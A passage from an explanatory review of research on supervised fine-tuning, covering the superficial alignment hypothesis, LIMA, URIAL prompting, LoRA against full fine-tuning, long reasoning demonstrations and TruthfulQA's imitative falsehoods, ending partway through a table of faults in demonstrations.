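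The researchers compared Llama-2 7B with Llama-2-chat, the assistant Meta made from it, on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Llama-2-chat had been through RLHF as well as SFT, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of example answers. But the researchers also tested Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only SFT, and the share of tokens outside the base model's top three was similarly low.

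The shifted tokens were mostly part of the stock phrasing of an assistant's answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry", "cannot", and the start of "Remember" in a closing reminder. In one answer, the key word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all unshifted. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and the gap kept narrowing after that.

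Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the hypothesis. It is good evidence that the tuned models drew most of their facts from the base models, but even a small share of shifted tokens can change the facts in an answer. In the 60-token answer about Marie Curie, the date is a single token, under 2% of the total. If 8% of the tokens shifted in an answer of that length, that would be four or five tokens, enough to change every fact in it. Which tokens shifted therefore matters more than the percentage.

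The test also makes the base model more likely to match the tuned model, because at every position it continues the tuned model's text. Once the answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", a direct reply is the natural continuation. Lin and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that the right opening is enough to draw out the base model's knowledge. But because each prediction depends on the preceding text, one shifted token can also redirect everything after it. If fine-tuning changes "Yes" to "No", the base model may predict every following word of the justification.

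An unshifted token can also be false. If the base model wrongly gives 1908 as the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize and the tuned model gives the same year, the analysis records no shift. The finding helps explain why SFT often leaves accuracy unchanged, since the tuned model mostly repeats what the base model would have output, whether true or false.

### An assistant made with a prompt

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a good enough prompt should work as well. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, which does not change the base model's weights. It places a general description of a helpful and honest assistant and three example exchanges before each user question. The researchers wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT: an engaging restatement of the question, a numbered list with details where appropriate, and a short summary. In one example, the user asks for ways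 to torture a friend, and the answer offers sympathy and better suggestions. The description and examples total 1,011 tokens and stay the same for every question.

GPT-4 then scored, from 1 to 5, several aspects of the answers to 800 ordinary prompts, including factuality. The table gives the factuality scores. "Simple template" means the base model received the question in a plain layout with no examples.

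| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Fine-tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.33 (Vicuna, SFT) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.50 | 4.29 (Mistral-Instruct, SFT) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 (Llama-2-chat, SFT and RLHF) |

The prompt raised Llama-2 7B's factuality score by a full point without changing its weights, and its three examples cannot have taught the model the answers to 800 questions. Part of the gain is probably real, because a base model given only a template often strays from the question, and staying on it gives the model more chance to use what it knows. But GPT-4, which judged the answers, may also have scored tidy ones too generously, as model judges tend to do. Plain examples without the ChatGPT style or the description of the assistant raised the score only to 3.56, which fits either explanation. People who checked samples of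 GPT-4's explanations approved 94.1% of them, though approving an explanation is easier than checking the facts independently.

URIAL scored higher than fine-tuning for the two stronger base models, but for Llama-2 7B the fine-tuned model, Vicuna, scored higher than URIAL. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and agents (models that act through tools) may still need fine-tuning, so their evidence for the hypothesis mainly covers conversation and general questions.

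"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" suggests that fine-tuning may sometimes make models forget. Mistral 7B with the URIAL prompt correctly answered that Facebook had renamed itself Meta, while Mistral-Instruct answered that it had not. This is only one question, and a Llama-2 7B that another team fine-tuned on LIMA's examples answered it correctly, with the right month, so fine-tuning does not always remove this fact.

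Developers have not acted on the prediction that a few examples are enough, as the size of the Olmo 3 and Nemotron datasets shows. Many of the examples in those datasets are in mathematics and code, where the case for a small set was always weakest. Critics have since argued that performance on some tasks keeps improving as examples are added, and a 2026 proposal restates the hypothesis in terms of task complexity.

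### Tuning some of the weights or all of them

Token-shift analysis gives a different picture when the fine-tuning method changes. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned several base models themselves, mainly from the Llama-2 family, on datasets ranging from LIMA's 1,000 examples to a mixture of 326,000 called Tulu-V2. For each they used two methods. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

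W′ = W + BA

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, which Ghosh and colleagues used, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. LoRA can still affect every answer, but it can change the model only in a limited number of directions.

LoRA models stayed close to their base models, diverging mainly in the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence. After that, the base model would have continued the sentence in much the same way. Full fine-tuning produced larger shifts throughout sentences and across all kinds of words. The idea that fine-tuning changes only stylistic tokens therefore fits the LoRA models well but not the fully tuned ones.

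GPT-4 Turbo also scored the answers out of 5, and full fine-tuning did worse on factuality. These are the scores for Llama-2 models trained on Tulu-V2.

| Base model | LoRA, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 326,000 | Full, 1,000 | Full, 326,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.48 | 3.72 | 2.13 | 3.35 |
| 13B | 3.76 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B | 4.25 | 4.43 | 3.12 | 3.75 |

At every model size, LoRA with 1,000 examples scored higher than full fine-tuning with 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models answer better from their pretraining knowledge than from anything they learned from the examples, and that full fine-tuning degrades that knowledge.

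The scores support a weaker conclusion. Factuality rose by 0.63 to 1.22 points as the data grew, whereas it should have fallen if full fine-tuning simply overwrote good knowledge with bad. On Alpaca, however, the 7B model's score fell from 2.46 with 1,000 examples to 2.07 with 52,000. After ChatGPT filtered Alpaca down to its best 9,000 examples, the fully tuned model scored 3.10. The quality of the examples evidently matters a good deal, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues, although LoRA on the full Alpaca set still scored higher, at 3.42.

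Training settings may explain much of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, for both methods. Their rate was five times the one that Zhou and colleagues had used for full fine-tuning, and developers normally choose a lower rate for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, Mistral 7B scored 1.20 for factuality and 1.77 for clarity, while the LoRA version scored 4.29 and 4.88. A model that had only lost some facts should still write clearly, so this one was probably damaged more broadly. Meta's Llama-2-chat also outscored all the 7B models that the team trained from the same base, which the team attributes to RLHF or better data.

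They report that a LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples beat a fully tuned model trained on 52,000 medical examples at answering medical questions, but their scores for the 7B models don't support this. The factuality scores were nearly equal, at 4.35 and 4.37, and the medical model was more helpful, at 4.38 against 4.21. The 70B scores would support the claim, but the scores listed for the 70B medical models are identical to those for the 13B ones, which looks like a copying error.

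The finding that LoRA learns nothing new from more data also needs qualifying, since LoRA's scores on Tulu-V2 rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 points as the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 326,000. This small gain may reflect better use of what the models already knew, but the scores can't rule out that the models gained new knowledge.

### Words borrowed from the examples

Ghosh and colleagues also traced where the false statements of fully tuned models came from. Four experts with doctorates in science or engineering went through answers phrase by phrase, checked claims against several sources, and marked whatever was false or unhelpful. About 72% of the marked phrases also appeared somewhere in the fine-tuning data, and about 89% of the tokens in them were shifted or marginal.

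In one case, a model was asked about the largest and shortest words in English, and its answer included material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. In another case, a user asked what causes the northern lights, and the model listed places to see them, because a training example had covered where to go. These examples were fine in their original setting, but the model learned some of their content and used it to answer different questions on similar subjects.

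The experts linked 87% of 1,000 marked phrases from fully tuned models to a training example about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. The researchers describe these links as causal, but the links rest on human judgement, and someone searching through thousands of examples for a related concept will often find one by chance. The much lower figure for LoRA suggests that chance is not the main explanation. The researchers also reworded some questions to remove the shared concept. In one case, the model answered correctly when the question referred to being credited with something instead of creating it, but other rewordings made no difference. A stronger test would be to delete the suspected example, retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappears.

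If the links are even roughly right, the second claim of the superficial alignment hypothesis is too strong for full fine-tuning. These models learned content as well as format from their examples, and some of that content made their answers worse.

### When the format asks for more than the model knows

The same study found that false statements can also arise without borrowed content. When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on LIMA's examples, the model gave long, detailed answers whether or not it had enough information to fill them. Often the opening was correct and the later details were invented. The training data is a plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues had excluded every Stack Exchange answer under 1,200 characters, and their wikiHow articles averaged about 1,800 tokens. The resulting set contains few informative answers that stop after two sentences.

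To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 cut LIMA's answers down to what was helpful and factual for the question, leaving code and summaries alone. They trained a second model on the shortened set and had the four experts compare the two fully tuned models. The experts found that invented details were much less common with the shortened set. In the detailed scores, which are for LoRA models, the shortened set raised factuality from 2.94 to 3.16 and helpfulness from 2.89 to 3.70, and lowered depth slightly, from 2.17 to 2.08.

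When asked who created Superman, the model with the original examples correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, then described two screen adaptations, the second of which it called an animated film from June 1996. The model with shortened examples gave only the two names and the year 1938. The team classed both answers as accurate but missed an error in the longer one, since the 1996 production was a television series that began in September.

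Training on shorter examples does not give a model knowledge it lacks. When asked for extinct species of bear, the first model listed 28 entries, many of them variations on the same Latin names and several labelled as sea lions. The second model listed only eight, but they included "black-legged kittens" and the polar bear, which is not extinct.

In this experiment, the model made fewer false statements when the examples were rewritten more briefly, although the questions and the base model's knowledge were the same. If a polished style only made mistakes harder to notice, the number would not have changed. The style of the examples must therefore have caused some of the false statements.

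A model that learns to give longer answers can make more mistakes even if its knowledge stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a model can make ten claims on a subject, and each of the three it knows best has a 95% chance of being right, while each of the other seven has a 60% chance. An answer with only the three best-known claims contains 0.15 false ones on average, or 5% of its claims. If the model has learned that a proper answer makes ten points, the expected number is 0.15 + 7 × 0.4, or 2.95, which is nearly 30% of its claims.

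The experiment changed content as well as style, because GPT-4 shortened the examples partly by removing claims. It may have removed the obscure ones first, which would have given the second model easier facts to imitate. A cleaner experiment would keep every claim and change only tone and layout. On this argument, those changes should affect accuracy much less. The features of style most likely to cause false statements are those that require a model to say more, such as length, level of detail and the number of items in a list.

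## Whether learning a format makes answers better

Shorter example answers led one model to make fewer false statements without adding to its knowledge, so the form of the examples can affect accuracy. Developers usually hope for more than this. They want good answers to some questions to make a model more accurate on others. Testing that takes two tasks. A developer fine-tunes a model on curated pairs that cover task A, and measures accuracy on task B before and after:

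transfer to B = accuracy on B after training − accuracy on B before training

The main problem is that the "before" figure can be too low. A base model that rambles can fail questions whose answers it has learned, so a gain on B may only mean that the model now gives an answer the scorer can read. Many studies also measure accuracy only on new questions from task A, where a gain is easier to get.

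### Scores that keep rising after the style has settled

If fine-tuning only selects a format, scores should stop rising soon after the model learns it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) on base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They trained each model on 100 examples, then 500, and so on up to 10,000 or the end of the dataset, and scored the models on benchmarks with checkable answers instead of by preference votes. The tasks were grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), multihop questions (questions that require combining two facts), programming problems, and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

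They fitted the scores with a power law, P = aD^(1/b), where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The table shows the scores this formula gives with their constants for Llama-3 8B. Instruction following appears twice because they tried two training sets.

| Task | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
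| Maths | 7.66 | 36 | 48 | 62 (7,500 examples) |
| Multihop questions | 7.77 | 21 | 28 | 32 (2,700) |
| Programming | 23.43 | 33 | 36 | 40 (10,000) |
| Instructions, Conifer data | 11.90 | 46 | 56 | 64 (5,000) |
| Instructions, Dolly data | 21.12 | 38 | 43 | 49 (15,000) |

Under this formula, ten times as many examples multiply the score by a fixed factor, 10^(1/b), which is 1.35 for maths but only 1.10 for programming. The benefit of each added example falls quickly. Going from 100 to 1,000 maths examples adds about 12 points, while the next 6,500 add about 14.

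The formula is less certain than the finding that scores rise with more examples. Each curve is fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, so other smooth, flattening curves would probably fit too. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. But the maths scores rose similarly on GSM1k, a separate benchmark that the researchers used to check whether the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

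To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers from Llama-3 8B and 70B. Each maths example followed a set format: sub-questions with their answers, then a marker and the final result. The models had mostly learned this format after 100 examples, and further training improved their use of it little. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full dataset.

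The researchers support this with a correlation between total mistakes and reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 for maths), but it adds little evidence. They compared only four versions of each model, and most wrong answers to a maths problem contain a reasoning error anyway. Formatting errors also correlated with the total (r² of 0.93). The error counts themselves are better evidence that style and accuracy improve at different rates.

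This contradicts the idea that a few examples are enough for every task. It less clearly contradicts the claim that abilities come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues wrote that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, but Raghavendra and colleagues restate this as "entirely" and allow that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. Their results also show how much the starting point matters, since models that began ahead on a task stayed ahead at every dataset size.

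### General examples against examples of the task

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and compared it with versions trained on 1,000 examples of the test task. On maths, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the maths version 46.5%. According to the fitted curve, even 100 maths examples would have given about 36%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers to the maths problems 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. On multihop questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the version trained on the task, which was also more accurate, at 36% against 21%.

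This comparison leaves out the untuned model, so it cannot show whether LIMA's examples transferred anything to maths. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing this. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. The direct question asked for a fact stated in the news item, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The two-step question also required another fact, such as who that singer's father is. The table gives the percentage each version of the model got right when the prompt included the news item.

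| Version of Llama-3 8B | Direct question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49 | 34 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 58 | 48 |
| Fine-tuned on older multihop questions | 86 | 71 |

The base model failed half of the direct questions even though the text it was given contained the answers. Much of that failure must come from not answering in a usable way, which learning a format can fix. LIMA's examples, which were not designed for this task, raised accuracy by 9 points on direct questions and 14 on two-step ones. Examples of multihop reasoning added much more, although they contained nothing about the new events.

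Without the news item in the prompt, training on the older questions still raised the direct score from 8 to 32. The training data didn't include the events, so the extra right answers must have come from scattered knowledge the model already had, or from better guesses. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but these differences are larger. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the news events instead of putting them in the prompt, the version with multihop training again did better on two-step questions, scoring 55% against 37%.

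So learning to answer can raise accuracy on questions the examples did not cover, with the largest gains when the model had the information but was not using it. This also fits the narrow imitation experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, in which training on 6,000 short trivia answers improved a trivia score.

### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Olmo 3, accepts much of this picture but rejects the word "superficial". He criticises the hypothesis in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and explains his reasons at more length in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the main part of pretraining, including SFT and RL.

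In the essay, Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on chat evaluations such as Chatbot Arena. He argues that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and thinks this is why Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. He also notes that RL on some maths problems can teach a base model to write out a full chain of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. This changes how the model solves problems as well as how its answers look.

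Lambert instead sees post-training as elicitation, which takes useful behaviours that the base model already produces some of the time and makes them reliable. He gives the example of OLMoE, an open model whose developers raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48 mainly by reworking post-training. One maths project reported gains with up to 14.3 million examples, which seems to count against elicitation, but Lambert reads its curve as showing that the great majority of the gain came early.

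Lambert therefore agrees with Zhou and colleagues that most ability comes from pretraining, but they disagree about what later training selects. If it selects only a format, accuracy should change little once the format is right, whereas selecting a way of solving problems could raise accuracy a lot. Lambert's view, elicitation, better fits the continuing rise in maths scores. Its weakness is that almost any improvement can count as bringing out a latent ability, and Lambert says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

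### Measuring the change in bits

A more recent proposal tries to settle the matter by defining "superficial" as a quantity of information. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of reaching score d, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

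C(T_d | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ d }

A program here is whatever a developer would have to add to the model. If a short prompt makes a base model solve 70% of maths problems, C(T_70% | θ) is at most the length of that prompt plus the code that runs it. Under the new definition, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks that would require a long program without the model need only a short one with it.

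Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues used three methods to build many programs and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score.

- A prompt: the program holds compressed instructions or examples and puts them before each question.
- Training data: the program holds a compressed set of examples, unpacks it, fine-tunes the model on it and then answers.
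- New weights: the program holds a low-rank correction to the model's weights, as in LoRA.

Compression connects the second method to the SFT loss. The model itself compresses the examples, and the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes. The compressed size in bits is the model's loss on the text, in nats, divided by ln 2. The 60-token answer that had a loss of 43.9 nats before training would take about 63 bits.

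The tasks were GSM8K maths, English-to-French translation, and instructions with checkable constraints. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, mostly taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before a later stage where Olmo's developers mix in instruction data. Without help, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The Python script takes up at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves no more than about 190 bytes for examples or instructions. With 151 kilobytes, the same model reached 78.4%. For translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

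The last few points can require far longer programs. Pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score, 67.6%, and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on instructions. SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. For the post-trained versions of the same models, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, and scores were higher, with SmolLM3's best maths score rising from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it reachable with a short program.

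The finished models in these comparisons had already been trained on data for the maths and instruction tasks, because the developers of both model families included it in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further tasks as a check. The 6.2-gigabyte figure also probably overstates how much information the maths task needs. A program of that length is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so it evidently stores a complete new set of weights. The researchers estimate that the maths dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, under 4 megabytes, so a much shorter program that contained the data and repeated the training might do as well.

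### What the new definition keeps and what it drops

Under the redefinition, the rising scores in Raghavendra and colleagues' curves no longer count against the hypothesis. Because the target score is part of the definition, a model can reach 72% with a few hundred bytes and still need much more for 90%. Rising scores then show how much more is needed to reach higher targets. The redefinition also allows a fair comparison of three arguments that used to be treated separately: that few examples are enough, that few weights need to change, and that a prompt may be enough.

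*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower test. It counted knowledge as superficial if retraining only the model's final layer could bring it out, and found that maths reasoning needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. In their tests, other programs were both shorter and more accurate.

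However, the new version of the hypothesis no longer mentions format. By its definition, a 545-byte program that raises a model's maths score from under 30% to 72% is superficial, though nobody using the model would call the difference superficial. The definition measures how much a developer must add, not whether the addition changes tone, method or facts. The researchers also deliberately leave open how short the program must be and how high the score, which makes the new version nearly as hard to refute as the old one.

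A small size also doesn't rule out learning facts. If a short question and its answer take 100 bits, 151 kilobytes could hold about 12,000 facts the model had never seen. That is a lot for one specialised subject but very few for a test that draws on all of Wikipedia. None of the three tasks mainly tests recall of facts. On a trivia benchmark, short programs should help with answers the model knows but gives badly, then stop helping once only questions it cannot answer remain. If so, the fact that a short program can adapt a model to maths is no reason to expect that a similarly short one would make it more truthful.

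### Worked reasoning from stronger models

The largest gains from small sets of examples came in early 2025, when researchers fine-tuned models on long worked solutions. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 curated problems with solutions. Its model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for secondary-school students, and averaged 72.8% over a set of benchmarks, up from 49.9% before fine-tuning. Training on more than 100,000 examples gave only 58.3%, which Ye and colleagues attribute to unfocused selection of problems. Yu and colleagues list s1, another 2025 model, as further evidence that about a thousand examples or fewer can be enough. Lambert is sceptical of both LIMO and LIMA because they encourage readers to think scale hardly matters.

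In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. These solutions include false starts, checks and changes of approach. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 | 90.8 |
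| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.9 | 57.0 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model of the previous year, scored 44.6% on AIME. The starting model was already an assistant that could answer maths questions readably, so learning to behave like an assistant cannot explain the rise. The training set covered maths and programming, so the table shows transfer to new problems but not to new subjects.

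Long solutions seem to be essential. Li and colleagues also trained the model on 4,600 short solutions from a public collection, and every maths score fell. Its MATH-500 score dropped from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it instead on the same number of long solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, raised that score to 89.2% and lengthened the average answer to an AIME problem from 825 tokens to 15,902.

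One short answer printed in the paper shows how extra length could help. The problem is to count the integers n for which a certain square root is a real number. The answer first derives that n must be over 1,000, then that it must be at most 100. It identifies the contradiction but drops the first condition and gives 100, when the correct count is 901. A model that had learned to recheck its cases might have found the faulty step.

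In a maths solution, the model uses the additional text to work out the answer, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. "Format" in this sense is quite different from layout and tone.

### Solutions with the content damaged

Li and colleagues then tested which part of the solutions mattered. They took 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives average scores over four maths benchmarks.

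| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with a wrong final answer | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
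| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. The paper gives the starting model's average as 56.7, but that model's four scores average 54.2. Training on correct solutions raised the average by about 12 points, and training on a separate set of about the same size with wrong answers raised it by about 9, roughly a quarter less. Scrambling 70% of the digits reduced the gain by about a third. Some of these differences may be noise, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one moves that score by 3.3 points. Removing a fifth of the sentences with reasoning phrases reduced the gain slightly more than removing all of them, which suggests that differences of about a point should be ignored.

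A solution with a wrong final answer can also be useful, since it may contain many sound steps and one slip. A model that already does arithmetic well is unlikely to unlearn it from examples in which some of the digits are still right. But when every digit was random, the model learned the nonsense and could no longer solve anything. Errors in the content are tolerable as long as pretraining and the rest of the example outweigh them.

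Models trained on solutions with shuffled steps wrote at length and used more phrases like "Alternatively" than the model trained on intact solutions. Over 92% of their answers opened with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. They had copied the style of careful reasoning, yet the model trained on fully shuffled steps gained only about 2 points. The useful part of the training solutions was the logical order of the steps, which is closer to a procedure than to surface style or a set of facts.

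### A procedure the model already had, or a new one

Li and colleagues' comparison with repeated sampling supports the view that fine-tuning elicits abilities a model already has. They let the untuned model try each competition problem up to 128 times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The fine-tuned model did about as well with one attempt as the untuned model did with 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little from training on the same 17,000 solutions. Seven of the eight models improved noticeably, but the gains were largest where the starting model could already find the answer occasionally.

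Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) matched full fine-tuning on most of the maths and programming tests while changing under 5% of the parameters. Ghosh and colleagues had found that LoRA left a model's knowledge mostly unchanged, so Li and colleagues infer that long reasoning depends more on learning patterns than on acquiring knowledge.

Other studies disagree on whether the ability is new. Yu and colleagues describe one in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, a gain that is hard to attribute to learning mathematics. They also cite work in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and a study in which trained models combined simple skills to solve more complex problems they had not seen. These results may not conflict. If a model can carry out each step but rarely connects ten of them, whether connecting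 them counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

The distinction matters in practice when a model has to transfer what it learned to other subjects. Li and colleagues tested their fully fine-tuned models on tasks outside the training set.

| Training data | MMLU (exams) | ARC-C (science) | Following instructions | MGSM (maths in several languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 49.4 | 78.7 | 42.3 |
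| 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek R1 | 73.0 | 49.0 | 77.8 | 33.7 |
| 17,000 solutions from QwQ | 78.4 | 49.5 | 75.8 | 33.0 |
| 7,000 solutions from QwQ | 79.8 | 48.6 | 70.6 | 30.1 |

The exam score rose by 4 to 6 points with one source of solutions and fell by a point with the other. Scores on science questions hardly changed. The multilingual maths score fell by at least 8 points, even though the training was on maths. Its starting score of 42.3 looks low for a model that solves 85% of MATH-500, so the scorer may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, which may explain part of the drop. While the competition maths score rose by 40 points, general knowledge scores changed by only a few points in either direction. A better procedure helps when the model can work out the answer, but much less when it has to recall a stored fact, such as someone's date of birth.

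### Demonstrations from people and from models

The largest of these gains came from training on solutions generated by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. Whether human solutions would have worked as well is unclear from Li and colleagues' comparison of short and long solutions, because the two sets differ in length and method as well as in source.

*Shape of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Chandra and colleagues on reasoning tasks, offers a more direct comparison. According to Yu and colleagues, it found that training a model on solutions paraphrased by a language model can work better than training it on manually written ones, even when the paraphrases contain errors. They suggest that a solution's similarity to what the model would write itself may matter more than its correctness.

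The SFT loss plausibly explains this. Training pushes hardest on tokens the model finds unlikely, whether they belong to a step of the argument or only to its phrasing. A human solution contains many wordings the model would not have chosen, while a paraphrase in the model's usual wording leaves less phrasing for training to change. Yu and colleagues also cite a study which found that a stronger model was not always a better teacher, and that solutions that moved steadily toward an answer could be more useful than ones with many branches.

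The balance could easily be different for factual answers. In a maths problem, a model with a sound method may recover from a wrong line in its training data, but a wrong date in a demonstration has no surrounding steps to expose it. Raghavendra and colleagues print a sample demonstration with a factual error of this kind. It splits a question about the actress Shirley Temple into two steps, as the format requires, but then says she was Chief of Staff, while the answer key beside it gives Chief of Protocol.

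## Errors and biases inherited from the demonstrator

The false job title in the Shirley Temple demonstration looks like a slip that few other writers would repeat. Other false statements recur in human writing because many people believe them, and a model trained on that writing lowers its loss by reproducing them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls false answers that have a high probability in the training data "imitative falsehoods". A model that fits the data better is more likely to give these answers.

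Not every false answer is of this kind. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. Hardly anyone would write 14812, so a closer fit to human text should make the mistake rarer. But when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People write that, so a closer fit makes the answer more likely. Lin, Hilton and Evans had pretraining on web text in mind, but SFT uses the same loss, so their definition also applies to demonstrations.

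### TruthfulQA and the size of the model

The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to proverbs. The researchers got 437 of them by testing draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping any that it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without this check. Since "No comment" counts as truthful, they also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best model and prompt gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

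Larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The table gives the results for GPT-3 with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The first and last columns together show that the largest model was less truthful overall than the smallest, even though it gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. The largest model almost never gave an answer that was true but uninformative, such as the smallest model's remark that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Larger models attempted more answers, and on these questions most of the additional attempts were wrong.

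Several checks suggest that popular misconceptions caused many of the errors. Larger models did better than smaller ones on ordinary trivia questions made by changing one to three words of the originals. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, also did worse as size increased, although the questions were not chosen to make it fail. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give a noncommittal answer.

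Leading models no longer show inverse scaling on TruthfulQA. An appendix to the original paper already showed scores starting to improve with size among the largest models from Anthropic and DeepMind and in OpenAI's InstructGPT. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from early 2025, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models. These models have had much more training after pretraining than GPT-3 had, so the reversal does not show that size alone prevents imitative falsehoods.

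In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) reports that across 63 base models, TruthfulQA scores fall as reasoning scores rise up to a certain model size, then rise with them beyond it. That size differs between model families. This pattern would explain why early studies found inverse scaling, but the evidence is uneven. Amin puts the turning point for the Pythia family at about 3.5 billion parameters, yet he also reports an almost perfect negative correlation between the two scores across all eight Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion.

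TruthfulQA scores need careful interpretation because a model could gain points by learning the style of a debunking answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) shows that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers two options, but according to *Judging by the Cover*, surface features such as word count and an opening negation still help to identify the true answer in that version.

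### Three faults in demonstrations

A developer who commissions demonstrations can end up with faults of different kinds, and collecting more answers does not help with all of them.

| Fault | Example | Effect of collecting more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | One annotator types 1908 instead of 1911 | The right answer stands out more clearly |
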